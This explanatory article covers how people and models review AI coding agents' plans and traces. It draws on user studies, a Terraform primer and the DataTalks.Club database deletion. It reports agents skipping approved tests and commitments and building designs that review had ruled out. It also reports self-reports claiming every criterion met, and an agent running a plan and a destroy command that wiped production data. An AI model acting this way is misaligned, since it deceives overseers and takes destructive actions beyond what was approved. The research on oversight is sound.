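The assumption leaves out what the agent believes about the search code and why. No particular result would count as failing the criterion. A better version, with invented file names, might be:

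```
Assumption A2:  All searches use one function, so a single filter
                there will hide every bookmark in Trash.
Evidence:       search/query.ts, function findBookmarks
Not inspected:  the mobile app
If false:       deleted bookmarks still appear in some searches
Tested by:      criterion C3

Criterion C3:   Save two bookmarks containing "lemon". Delete one.
                Searching for "lemon" on web and mobile finds 1.
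                Restore it. The same searches find 2, and the
                restored bookmark keeps its lists and tags.
Decided by:     test file trash-search
Expected:       all checks pass
```

The reviewer can open the named function, and a colleague who knows that the mobile app has its own search code can reject A2 before the agent writes any code. C3 specifies numbers that would come out differently if the feature were broken. The agent will probably write the test itself and could write one that passes regardless of what the software does, but the reviewer can compare that test with the steps in the plan.

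### Sixteen developers review plans

Felder and colleagues then asked 16 developers to plan two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One was a Trash folder, and the other let users reorder and pin bookmarks within a list. Each developer planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They revised each plan until they believed an agent could carry it out reliably on its own.

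The researchers split the developers' comments and messages into single requests and sorted them by purpose.

| Purpose of request | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Required behaviour of the software | 15 | 7 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| How to build the feature | 6 | 7 |
| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| Steering the agent or session | 2 | 8 |
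| Endorsing part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **83** | **54** |

With Waypoint, developers made fewer requests to tidy up the plan and more about what the software should do and how to verify it. Some of the increase in verification requests is unsurprising, because Waypoint shows a checklist of criteria and prompts the reviewer to add to it.

Review also took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint, against 8.2 with ordinary plan mode. Per hour of review, developers made about seven requests about behaviour or verification with Waypoint and about six without it, so most of the increase came with the extra time. The format may have given them more to ask about, or they may have found more problems simply because they looked for longer. (Both times include waiting for the agent to revise the plan.)

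After each session the developers answered three quiz questions from memory, two about the codebase and one about their own plan. Their scores did not differ significantly between the two tools. But they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes when they used Waypoint (3.88 on a five-point scale, against 3.38 with the other tool). Fifteen of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

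Perhaps they did understand more and three questions were too few to show it. Felder and colleagues reasonably argue that a reviewer needs to judge a plan's scope, assumptions and evidence, and can do so without knowing the whole codebase. The quiz didn't measure this ability either. The rise in willingness is also uncertain, because chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one test in 28, and the researchers tested more than twenty questionnaire items separately.

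A bigger limitation is that the researchers planted no mistakes in the plans. The study therefore can't measure the unsafe approval rate or establish whether developers who felt readier to approve a Waypoint plan had good reason to.

### Plausible plans and misplaced trust

An older experiment, reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), did include flawed plans. In it, 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, for six simulated everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The assistant's plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

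The published averages imply that participants who could not edit the plans trusted 87% of the flawed ones and 87% of the correct ones. Trusting the flawed plans is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were too plausible, since even the flawed ones had a clear structure and covered most of the request. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so more suspicion would have been natural.

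At least one flaw was hard to see in the plan. A user wanted two currency trades, and the plan put both in one step. The assistant took exactly one action per step, so it made only one trade. The tutorial had explained this rule, but nothing in the plan showed that a trade would be missing. He et al. propose showing the predicted action next to each step, which would make such an omission visible.

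Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Editing slightly improved the currency plan, raising the task's success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of all three plans that had been correct. Developers using Waypoint mostly avoided this risk because they left 56 comments for the agent and made only two direct edits.

Even when the plan was flawless, the assistant got the result wrong in 235 of 717 cases. Current agents are much more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, so that error rate is out of date. The finding about people's trust may still hold, because newer models write plans that are at least as plausible.

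Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current agent. The closest later evidence is *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), a small study in which people planned analytical tasks with a language model. Their trust averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale during the task, whereas their trust in language models in general had averaged 3.6 beforehand. They checked intermediate results less and less as the session went on. The study attributes the decline in checking partly to fatigue, so growing trust may not be the main cause.

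Letting reviewers request revisions to a plan might also give them false confidence. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 GPT-4o plans correctly. When they could first ask the model to rewrite part of the plan, the average fell to 1.38 and their trust rose slightly, though neither change was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected.

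Explanations raised the score to 1.76, but each one explicitly told participants whether the plan was correct before they decided. An agent's own justification may not be accurate about whether its plan is correct, so this result is weak evidence that stated reasons help reviewers.

### What agents did after approval

Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without supervision. Every implementation passed all the tests for its task, and so did 16 implementations made without a plan. But the tests did not cover the user interface, so one agent working from an ordinary plan passed even though it stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned web and mobile changes. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers using test results as guarantees that code is correct, and such a developer might have accepted this incomplete implementation.

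The researchers therefore checked whether agents followed 51 individual commitments. Each was a request that a developer had made during review, that had entered the accepted plan, and that could be checked against the code, tests or logs. Agents followed 31 of 33 commitments with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary plan mode.

In six of the seven failures with ordinary plans, the agent did not carry out tests, final checks or step-by-step delivery. For example, one developer asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement in the original ticket. The agent added this to the plan and the developer approved it, but the run ended without the comparison.

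In two other cases, the agent built something that the review had ruled out. One developer wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code individually, so the plan introduced a shared module. The agent created the module, connected one place to it, and changed the others individually across 34 files. In a Waypoint run, the plan explicitly excluded one way of setting a list's sort order, but the agent used it anyway. If a plan names a rejected alternative, a reviewer can later search the code for it.

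The gap between 31 of 33 and 11 of 18 is encouraging, but the plan format may not have caused it. Waypoint also tells the agent to check each criterion during the work and record evidence, and the two groups of commitments differed in kind. Implementation took longer and cost more with Waypoint, averaging 21.7 minutes and $4.15, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 without it. Agents added an average of 7.6 test cases with Waypoint and 3.3 without it.

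The completion records also need some caution because they are the agents' own accounts. Waypoint agents marked as met all 161 criteria that a command or test could decide, including in the two runs where they had broken a commitment. A person had yet to judge another 49 criteria.

### How often agents depart from plans

Two larger studies suggest that departures are common, at least with smaller or older models. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix a software bug. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it and validate the fix. They scored each run by

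*PC = (C × O × F)^(1/3)*

where *C* is the share of planned phases that occurred and *O* is the share that first occurred in the planned order. *F* falls below 1 if the agent added other kinds of work. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and stops has *C* = 0.5, *O* = 0.5 and *F* = 1, for a score of about 0.63.

Some models followed the plan much more closely than others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. When told to fix the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small, a small coding model, still reproduced it first. Liu and colleagues think that agents also lose track of the plan as file contents and error messages pile up. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates.

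Agents were sometimes right to depart from the plan. Without a plan, they fixed some bugs that they had failed to fix with one, because the plan had led them to write a faulty reproduction test and keep trying to pass it. Giving agents the standard plan with a phase removed could also lead to worse results than giving them no plan. These plans were standing instructions from the agent's designers, though, and no user had reviewed them.

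Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether models carried out plans they had written themselves. Across three models, only 12% to 25% of runs on software bugs completed every declared step in order, even though the measure allowed extra actions between steps. Models completed longer plans much less often. With Qwen3.6, the share fell from 48% for the shortest plans to about 4% for plans of more than ten steps.

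This is a much stricter test than counting commitments separately. If an agent keeps each commitment 94% of the time, as in the Waypoint runs, and failures are independent, it will keep all the commitments in a ten-commitment plan only about 54% of the time. At the 61% rate for ordinary plans, it will almost never keep all ten.

### Approval as a commitment

Felder and colleagues describe an accepted plan as a record of what the developer allowed the agent to do. It does not ensure that the agent will do all of that work. A developer who approves a plan because it includes a final security check can reasonably treat that check as a condition of approval, but the agent may still skip it.

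Checking actions one at a time is a poor way to catch broken commitments. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to follow hostile instructions. But in seven of the nine broken commitments, the agent left something out, and when an agent omits a test, the classifier has no action to review. To catch an omission, someone has to go through the list of commitments and look for each one in the finished work. Felder and colleagues recommend giving every commitment a permanent identifier, linking it to evidence, and marking whether that evidence comes from the agent or from an independent check.

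Software can also enforce a plan's structure. Oota and colleagues built programs that control how the agent moves through its plan, instead of leaving this to the model. Success on the software tasks rose from 36% to 44%, but an agent that follows a plan strictly will also carry out the plan's mistakes.

Suppose the agent adding the Trash folder discovers halfway through that the mobile app has its own search function, which makes assumption A2 false. If the agent carries on as planned, deleted bookmarks will stay visible on phones. If it changes the design without telling the developer, it will build something the developer hasn't approved. The agent should stop, show which assumption failed and ask for approval of the revised part.

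## Showing reviewers the agent's steps and reasons

An agent that stops partway through a task to ask for approval usually shows the reviewer what it has done so far and why. This account, which researchers call a trace, can include the plan, a line of text for each action, the agent's reasons and screenshots of the pages it visited. A reviewer who follows the reasoning may notice where it went wrong, or may find it sensible and approve without checking anything.

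*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies using Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the last two studies, participants judged answers the agent had already produced rather than deciding whether to let an action go ahead, but finding a mistake in the agent's account takes much the same work in either case.

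### Errors in a list of steps

Magentic-UI's original display lists every action, summarizes each group of actions, and shows screenshots alongside. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any point. Together, they and the agent got a pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a list of tuna appetizers wrong in five of ten, and a calculation of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve.

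The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. Six times the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items and the participant believed it, although only two were in the browser's cart. Other participants complained that the text was long and repetitive, which made it hard to catch up after looking away. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

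### Flowchart, citations and specification

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The citation design explained the answer in a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification broke the request into requirements, ticked those the agent had met, and listed assumptions that affected the answer, for example that a family buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests.

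| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The specification did best but also took longest. Each design had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have done best because the errors in its tasks were easier to find.

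Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can visit the right pages in the right order and still misread one of them, and the flowchart would then look the same as for a correct run.

Participants also wanted to see the agent's process. They found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, and went back to the original trace more often when using it than when using the other designs. When eight people ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the original step list came first on average, even though it was the least popular display overall.

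### Faster and more confident, with the same errors missed

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers again did this by hand and relied on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick.

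Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original step list. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Step list | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
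| Time, errors caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, errors missed (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* measures how large a difference between two averages is compared with the usual variation between individual results:

*g* = *J* × (new average − old average) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. When participants caught an error, they did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the ratio is 0.67, and the correction reduces it to 0.65. If the times follow a bell curve, an average catch with the new interface was faster than about 74% of catches with the old one. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

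With only twelve participants, most of these results could be due to chance, even where *g* is large. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized decline to a large improvement, so we can't tell whether the interface helps people judge answers correctly. It may also save no time. The rise in confidence is the only result in the table whose interval excludes zero, and only barely. That calculation treats the 22 missed errors as independent, but they came from at most 12 people, so the true uncertainty is larger.

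The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either the step list or the new interface. Overall accuracy rose with the new interface because they accepted all 24 right answers instead of 22. In this sample, setting out the requirements and assumptions didn't help participants catch more errors, and those who missed an error were more confident that they were right than with the step list.

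Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that mistaken green ticks contributed to this confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, when the error was elsewhere. One said they could verify individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. However, several participants used the web to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. People reviewing an agent's work in everyday settings would probably not do this.

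### When an explanation makes checking worthwhile

Before language models were common, many studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their scores, even if they didn't understand the explanations.

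In experiments with 1,626 people, the AI was about as accurate as its users. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the beer reviews, participants were 89% accurate without explanations and 88% accurate when the AI highlighted the words behind its recommendation. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, though book reviews were a partial exception. Explanations written by an expert did no better.

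Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to lose, and are not hopelessly gullible. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people had little reason to check.

A simplified version of the argument is that trusting an AI has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that it is wrong and *L* is what a mistake would cost the reviewer. If a check takes effort *c* and reliably finds mistakes, checking is cheaper than trusting when

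*c* < *p* × *L*

A good explanation lowers *c*. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose the correct exit from a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. In large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's path was highlighted, because they could see it pass through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help even in large mazes, because following them was nearly as tedious as solving the maze.

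In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as expected from the argument. Having nothing to lose may also help explain why Anthropic's testers approved so many dangerous commands.

The maze results don't apply directly to an agent's reasons, because the researchers designed every wrong explanation to contain a visible error. An agent that misreads a price can give a coherent reason for its answer, and making that reason shorter and clearer only makes it quicker to read. An explanation helps reviewers catch a wrong answer only if it looks different from the explanation they would see for a right one.

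### Language models as explainers

Experiments with language models are consistent with this. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave science and mathematics problems to people who mostly could not solve them. Each group of 25 participants saw a model's answers, half of which were wrong, along with one of five kinds of support.

| Support shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
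|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

Arguments on one side made people accept more answers of both kinds. Arguments on both sides were the most promising, but they improved on no explanation by about seven decisions out of 96, a gap that chance could easily produce.

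Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a similar result from an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers without helping them tell which were correct.

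Reviewers may also read an explanation instead of the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, with two source documents one click away. Participants who saw no real explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those who saw one. But those who saw explanations did not follow significantly more wrong advice, possibly because they returned to the documents when an explanation looked flawed. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links, so putting the evidence in the same window probably matters a lot.

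*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared passages retrieved from a source document with explanations written by a model. Both made checking faster without lowering overall accuracy, but people given the model's explanations were worse at spotting its errors.

### Model reviewers that become stricter

A model reviewer does not get bored and can read a long trace in seconds. The usual worry is that an agent's confident account will fool it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem when it tested five models on 19 restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Half of the time it violated one of them, and the evidence then always included a customer review that revealed the violation.

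The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied the account of how the assistant reached its choice. Some reviewers saw no trace, others a four-step summary, and others a detailed walkthrough of every criterion. The most detailed trace also included a claim that the assistant had rechecked the criterion in question. This claim was false when the recommendation violated that criterion.

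With no trace, the models missed 1.4% of bad recommendations and wrongly rejected 39% of good ones. With the detailed trace, they missed none but wrongly rejected 60% of good ones. The fall in misses amounts to only about four judgements out of 285, while false alarms rose by about 60.

The models had become stricter without becoming much better at telling good recommendations from bad. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates these two changes. Suppose a reviewer gives every recommendation a suspicion score and rejects those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad recommendations but also rejects more good ones. A reviewer who gets better at telling them apart gives bad recommendations higher scores relative to good ones, and so can catch more bad ones without rejecting more good ones.

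Let *H* be the share of bad recommendations that a reviewer rejects and *F* the share of good ones. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the scores of good and bad recommendations. The criterion *c* describes the threshold (not the effort of checking, as above), and a lower value means a stricter reviewer. Between no trace and the detailed trace, *d′* rose only from 2.42 to 2.66, while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.59. Overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

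If half of 1,000 recommendations were bad, the detailed trace would prevent 7 misses and add 105 false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 were bad, the trace would add nearly 1,500 false alarms for each miss it prevented.

The effect varied widely between models. Two of Anthropic's Claude models changed little, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 96% with the most elaborate trace. Qwen3-Next was almost exactly as confident when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so filtering by confidence would not remove these errors.

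Many of the false alarms arose because the reviews in the version above did not identify the restaurant they described. A model could read that a meal was overpriced without knowing whether the review was about the recommended restaurant, and the models cited this problem in about 60% of the false alarms. When the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, the models stopped citing this problem, and false alarms across all the traces fell from 592 to 342. The models still caught at least 94.7% of bad recommendations in every condition.

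Even with the labels, longer traces still increased false alarms in three of the five models. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the model rejected a good recommendation because one of the criteria had no review confirming it. A more detailed trace contains more claims, so a reviewer that treats every unconfirmed claim as a failure will have more reasons to reject the recommendation.

The restaurant reviewers always had the evidence that exposed a false claim, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Anthropic's finding that Claude Code's classifier caught fewer excessive actions when it could read the agent's explanations. Chen and colleagues did not test errors that the available evidence didn't reveal, and a persuasive trace could be much more dangerous in those cases.

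### Writing a justification that can fail

The agent that proposed deleting "inactive" customer records justified this by citing a retention policy. In the 40,000-row case, a more useful justification might be:

```
Claim:        these 40,000 customers are inactive
Evidence:     last_login is blank for 39,960 of them and
              before 2024-12-05 for 40 (query attached)
Looked for:   a reason for the blank dates, in signup records
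              and import notes
Not found:    any reason
Not searched: the log of today's changes to the database
Wrong if:     any of these customers has placed an order
              since 2024-12-05
```

Evidence belongs next to the claim it supports, as in Waypoint's labelled assumptions and the links in the approval ledger. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. But a link helps only if someone compares the source with the claim. Several people in the Magentic-UI studies approved wrong answers because supporting evidence was present, without examining all of it.

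Links can also help a model reviewer find what an agent has left out. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues wrote software that, without using a language model, groups an agent's actions or code with the original passages that document them. They asked eight models to find consequential choices that a user should know about. In one set of tasks, the researchers had changed a program's behavior in ways its existing tests did not detect. With the grouped evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 0.46 to 0.67 at locating the changed code, but stayed at 0.60 at understanding the changes. Even when a model finds the right passage, a person may still need to work out why it matters.

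The agent should report the search that found nothing, because a blank result can mean several things. In the aquarium task, the agent replaced a missing youth price with an estimate, which half of the affected participants overlooked. One participant preferred the specification because it was the only summary that showed what the agent had failed to find. The justification should also name the places the agent searched, so that the reviewer can judge whether the gap matters. Otherwise a trusting reviewer may ignore the gap, and a strict one may reject the proposal for lack of proof. In the example, the only place the agent didn't search is the log that would show its own conversion step emptying the dates.

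Like the wall in the maze, the "wrong if" line shows the reviewer what would disprove the claim. Customers must log in to place an order, so one recent order would disprove it. Software can check for recent orders in a second. It would find none in the case where only 40 abandoned accounts match, and probably thousands in the 40,000-row case. Sun and colleagues describe a real check that could not have disproved a claim in this way. An agent's connection tests passed, but they had used saved responses and never contacted the live service.

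An agent seeking approval could still choose a condition that its proposal is sure to meet, and a model trained to persuade might become good at this. Reviewers should therefore be able to add their own conditions, and software other than the agent should test them. For example, a reviewer who doubts the blank dates could ask how many of the 40,000 customers had a login date on record yesterday. Last night's backup would show 39,960 more customers with a login date than today's records do.

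## Terraform plans: a preview of what will change

Engineers who run cloud systems already have software, such as HashiCorp's Terraform, that predicts the effect of a change without relying on an agent's account. An engineer writes a configuration, a file that lists the servers, databases and networks that should exist and their settings. Terraform works out what it would have to create, alter or delete to match the file, and can print the result before it changes anything. HashiCorp calls this list of expected changes a plan.

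A plan is a dry run, a prediction of what a command would do. Unlike Wu and colleagues' sandbox, Terraform only calculates the effects, so it can preview changes to systems that would be impractical to copy. The preview is only as accurate as the information it is based on.

### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform keeps a record of the objects it manages in a state file. It gets the current settings of those objects through a provider, a plug-in for a particular cloud service. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first updates the record with these settings, then compares it with the configuration and proposes changes that would make the two match.

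Let *C* be the set of resources in the configuration and *S* the set in the state file. Then

*create* = *C* \ *S*

*destroy* = *S* \ *C*

where *C* \ *S* means everything in *C* that is not in *S*. If a resource is in both sets but its settings differ, Terraform updates it. Some cloud services cannot change a particular setting on an existing object, and in that case Terraform deletes the object and creates a new one.

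Terraform needs the record to match names in the configuration to real objects. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server called "foo" in the configuration, which Amazon identifies only as i-abcd1234. Early prototypes of Terraform had no state file and labeled the objects instead, but not every service supports labels. Because Terraform now relies on the record, the comparison leaves out any object that exists in the cloud but is missing from *S*.

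### One setting, one empty database

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in a database on RDS, Amazon's managed database service. An auditor asks for encryption, and an agent changes one setting in the configuration. Shortened, and with invented names, the plan looks like this:

```
# aws_db_instance.customers must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
    ~ endpoint          = "customers.example" -> (known after apply)
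    ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
      # (40 unchanged attributes hidden)
  }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol "~" marks a changed setting, and "-/+" means that Terraform will delete the database and then create another. Terraform has to replace the database because RDS can encrypt one only when creating it, as Snyk's *RDS instance is not using encrypted storage* explains. The new database will have the same name and nearly the same settings, but it won't contain any customer records.

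The plan is accurate, and a reviewer who knows Terraform will stop at "forces replacement". Someone in a hurry may read only the last line, where one addition and one deletion look like an even swap. HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* shows the same summary line for the replacement of a randomly generated pet name.

A user who made this edit asked in a HashiCorp forum thread, *Terraform attempts to destroy existing aws_db_instance*, why the database had to be destroyed when they had only wanted to add encryption. In another thread, *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, a user reported that after a small change elsewhere, the plan would replace their test database. They suspected the encryption setting but weren't sure, and they were due to set up the production database on Monday.

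It is safer to make an encrypted copy of a snapshot (a saved copy of the database) and build the new database from that. But the UK Ministry of Justice's *RDS Snapshots*, a guide for its cloud engineers, warns against later tidying up the code by removing the line that names the snapshot. With the ministry's setup, removing that line replaces the database again, this time with an empty one.

The guide also explains that when Terraform replaces a resource, it deletes the old one using settings from the state file, not from the new edit. The ministry's engineers ran into this problem when they tried to turn off the final snapshot that Terraform takes before deleting a database. By the same logic, an agent that turned on encryption and a final snapshot in the same edit would get no snapshot. The plan would show the snapshot setting changing to the safer value, which could easily reassure a careful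 reviewer.

### Between review and execution

By default, `terraform apply`, the command that carries out changes, makes a new plan and waits for the user to type "yes". A team can also save a plan to a file, review it and apply it later. Terraform then makes only the changes in the file, without another confirmation prompt. This ties approval to exact actions, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for agents generally.

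The infrastructure may have changed since the review. HashiCorp warns that an unsaved plan may no longer describe what will happen, and advises checking the final plan before applying it. Terraform does part of this check itself for saved plans. Each state file has a serial number, which increases with every new record, and a lineage, which identifies the series of records the file belongs to. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform will not apply a saved plan unless both values match those in the latest state file.

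Suppose a reviewer approves a plan based on serial 41. If a colleague applies another change through Terraform that afternoon, the serial rises to 42 and Terraform rejects the approved plan. If the colleague instead changes a setting by hand on Amazon's website, Terraform writes no new record, so the serial stays at 41 and the check passes even though the record is now out of date.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

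Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code used Terraform to delete the system behind its course platform, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev teaches Terraform himself. He described what happened in a newsletter post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and later in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

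He was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud and added it to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform. Combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He had also just changed laptops. He thought the state file was in shared storage, but it was still on the old machine.

At about 10 p.m. Claude Code ran a plan, which proposed to create about a hundred resources where Grigorev expected five or six. Because *S* was empty, *C* \ *S* was all of *C*, so Terraform planned to build the whole course platform again. Grigorev noticed the number, but he was running Claude Code with permission checks off, and the agent was already applying the plan. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so many resources. The agent correctly answered that Terraform had no record of anything existing.

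Some duplicates existed by then. Grigorev told the agent to delete only those, to leave production alone and to show him the list first. While the agent deleted them through Amazon's command-line tool, he fetched the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that the production state file had replaced the nearly empty one.

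The agent then proposed to finish the job with `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This command plans as if *C* were empty, so it deletes everything in *S*. *S* now held the course platform instead of the duplicates it would have held a few minutes earlier.

| Action | What Grigorev saw beforehand | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
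| Create about 100 resources | A plan, as the agent was already applying it | Nobody; Grigorev cancelled it partway |
| Delete the duplicates one by one | He asked for a list; neither account mentions whether he got one | Grigorev, by instruction |
| Destroy everything in the state file | The agent's reason; neither account mentions a plan | Grigorev, by agreeing or not objecting |

Accounts of the last approval differ slightly. In his post, Grigorev writes that the idea looked logical, so he did not stop the agent. In the interview, he recalls thinking "let's nuke it", which Rootly's summary describes as approval. Normally `terraform destroy` prints a plan and waits for a "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation. So he accepted a command and a reason for it without reading a list of what it would delete.

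The unread destroy plan would have been accurate and would have listed the course database, because Terraform had the correct record of production by then. The stated reason was plausible, and it would have been a good one before the state file changed. A justification can go out of date in a few minutes, and a reviewer can't tell from its wording that it has.

Press accounts make this sequence less clear. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop, without distinguishing the missing state file from its later replacement. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the agent ran the destroy command to prepare for a correct setup, and that both websites went down. Grigorev describes the command as part of the cleanup and mentions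 losing only the course platform. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* omits that Grigorev recovered the data.

Grigorev nearly lost the data because the automatic nightly backups had disappeared along with the database. He paid about 10% more on his cloud bill for faster support, and Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he could not see. They used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone.

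### A wrong record of the present

Terraform calculated both of that night's bad plans correctly, but from the wrong *S*. A state file can also be wrong without anyone moving it. HashiCorp warns that some cloud services return "not found" when a user lacks permission, so Terraform plans to create something that already exists. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes two old versions of Terraform that could report success while emptying the state file. Large organisations often skip updating the state from the provider because it is slow, which leaves the stored record as the only baseline.

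The usual remedy is to keep the state file in shared storage, with a lock that stops two people from running Terraform at once. Grigorev has since done this, and it would have prevented the first mistake. Shared storage ensures that everyone uses the same state file, but that file may still be incomplete.

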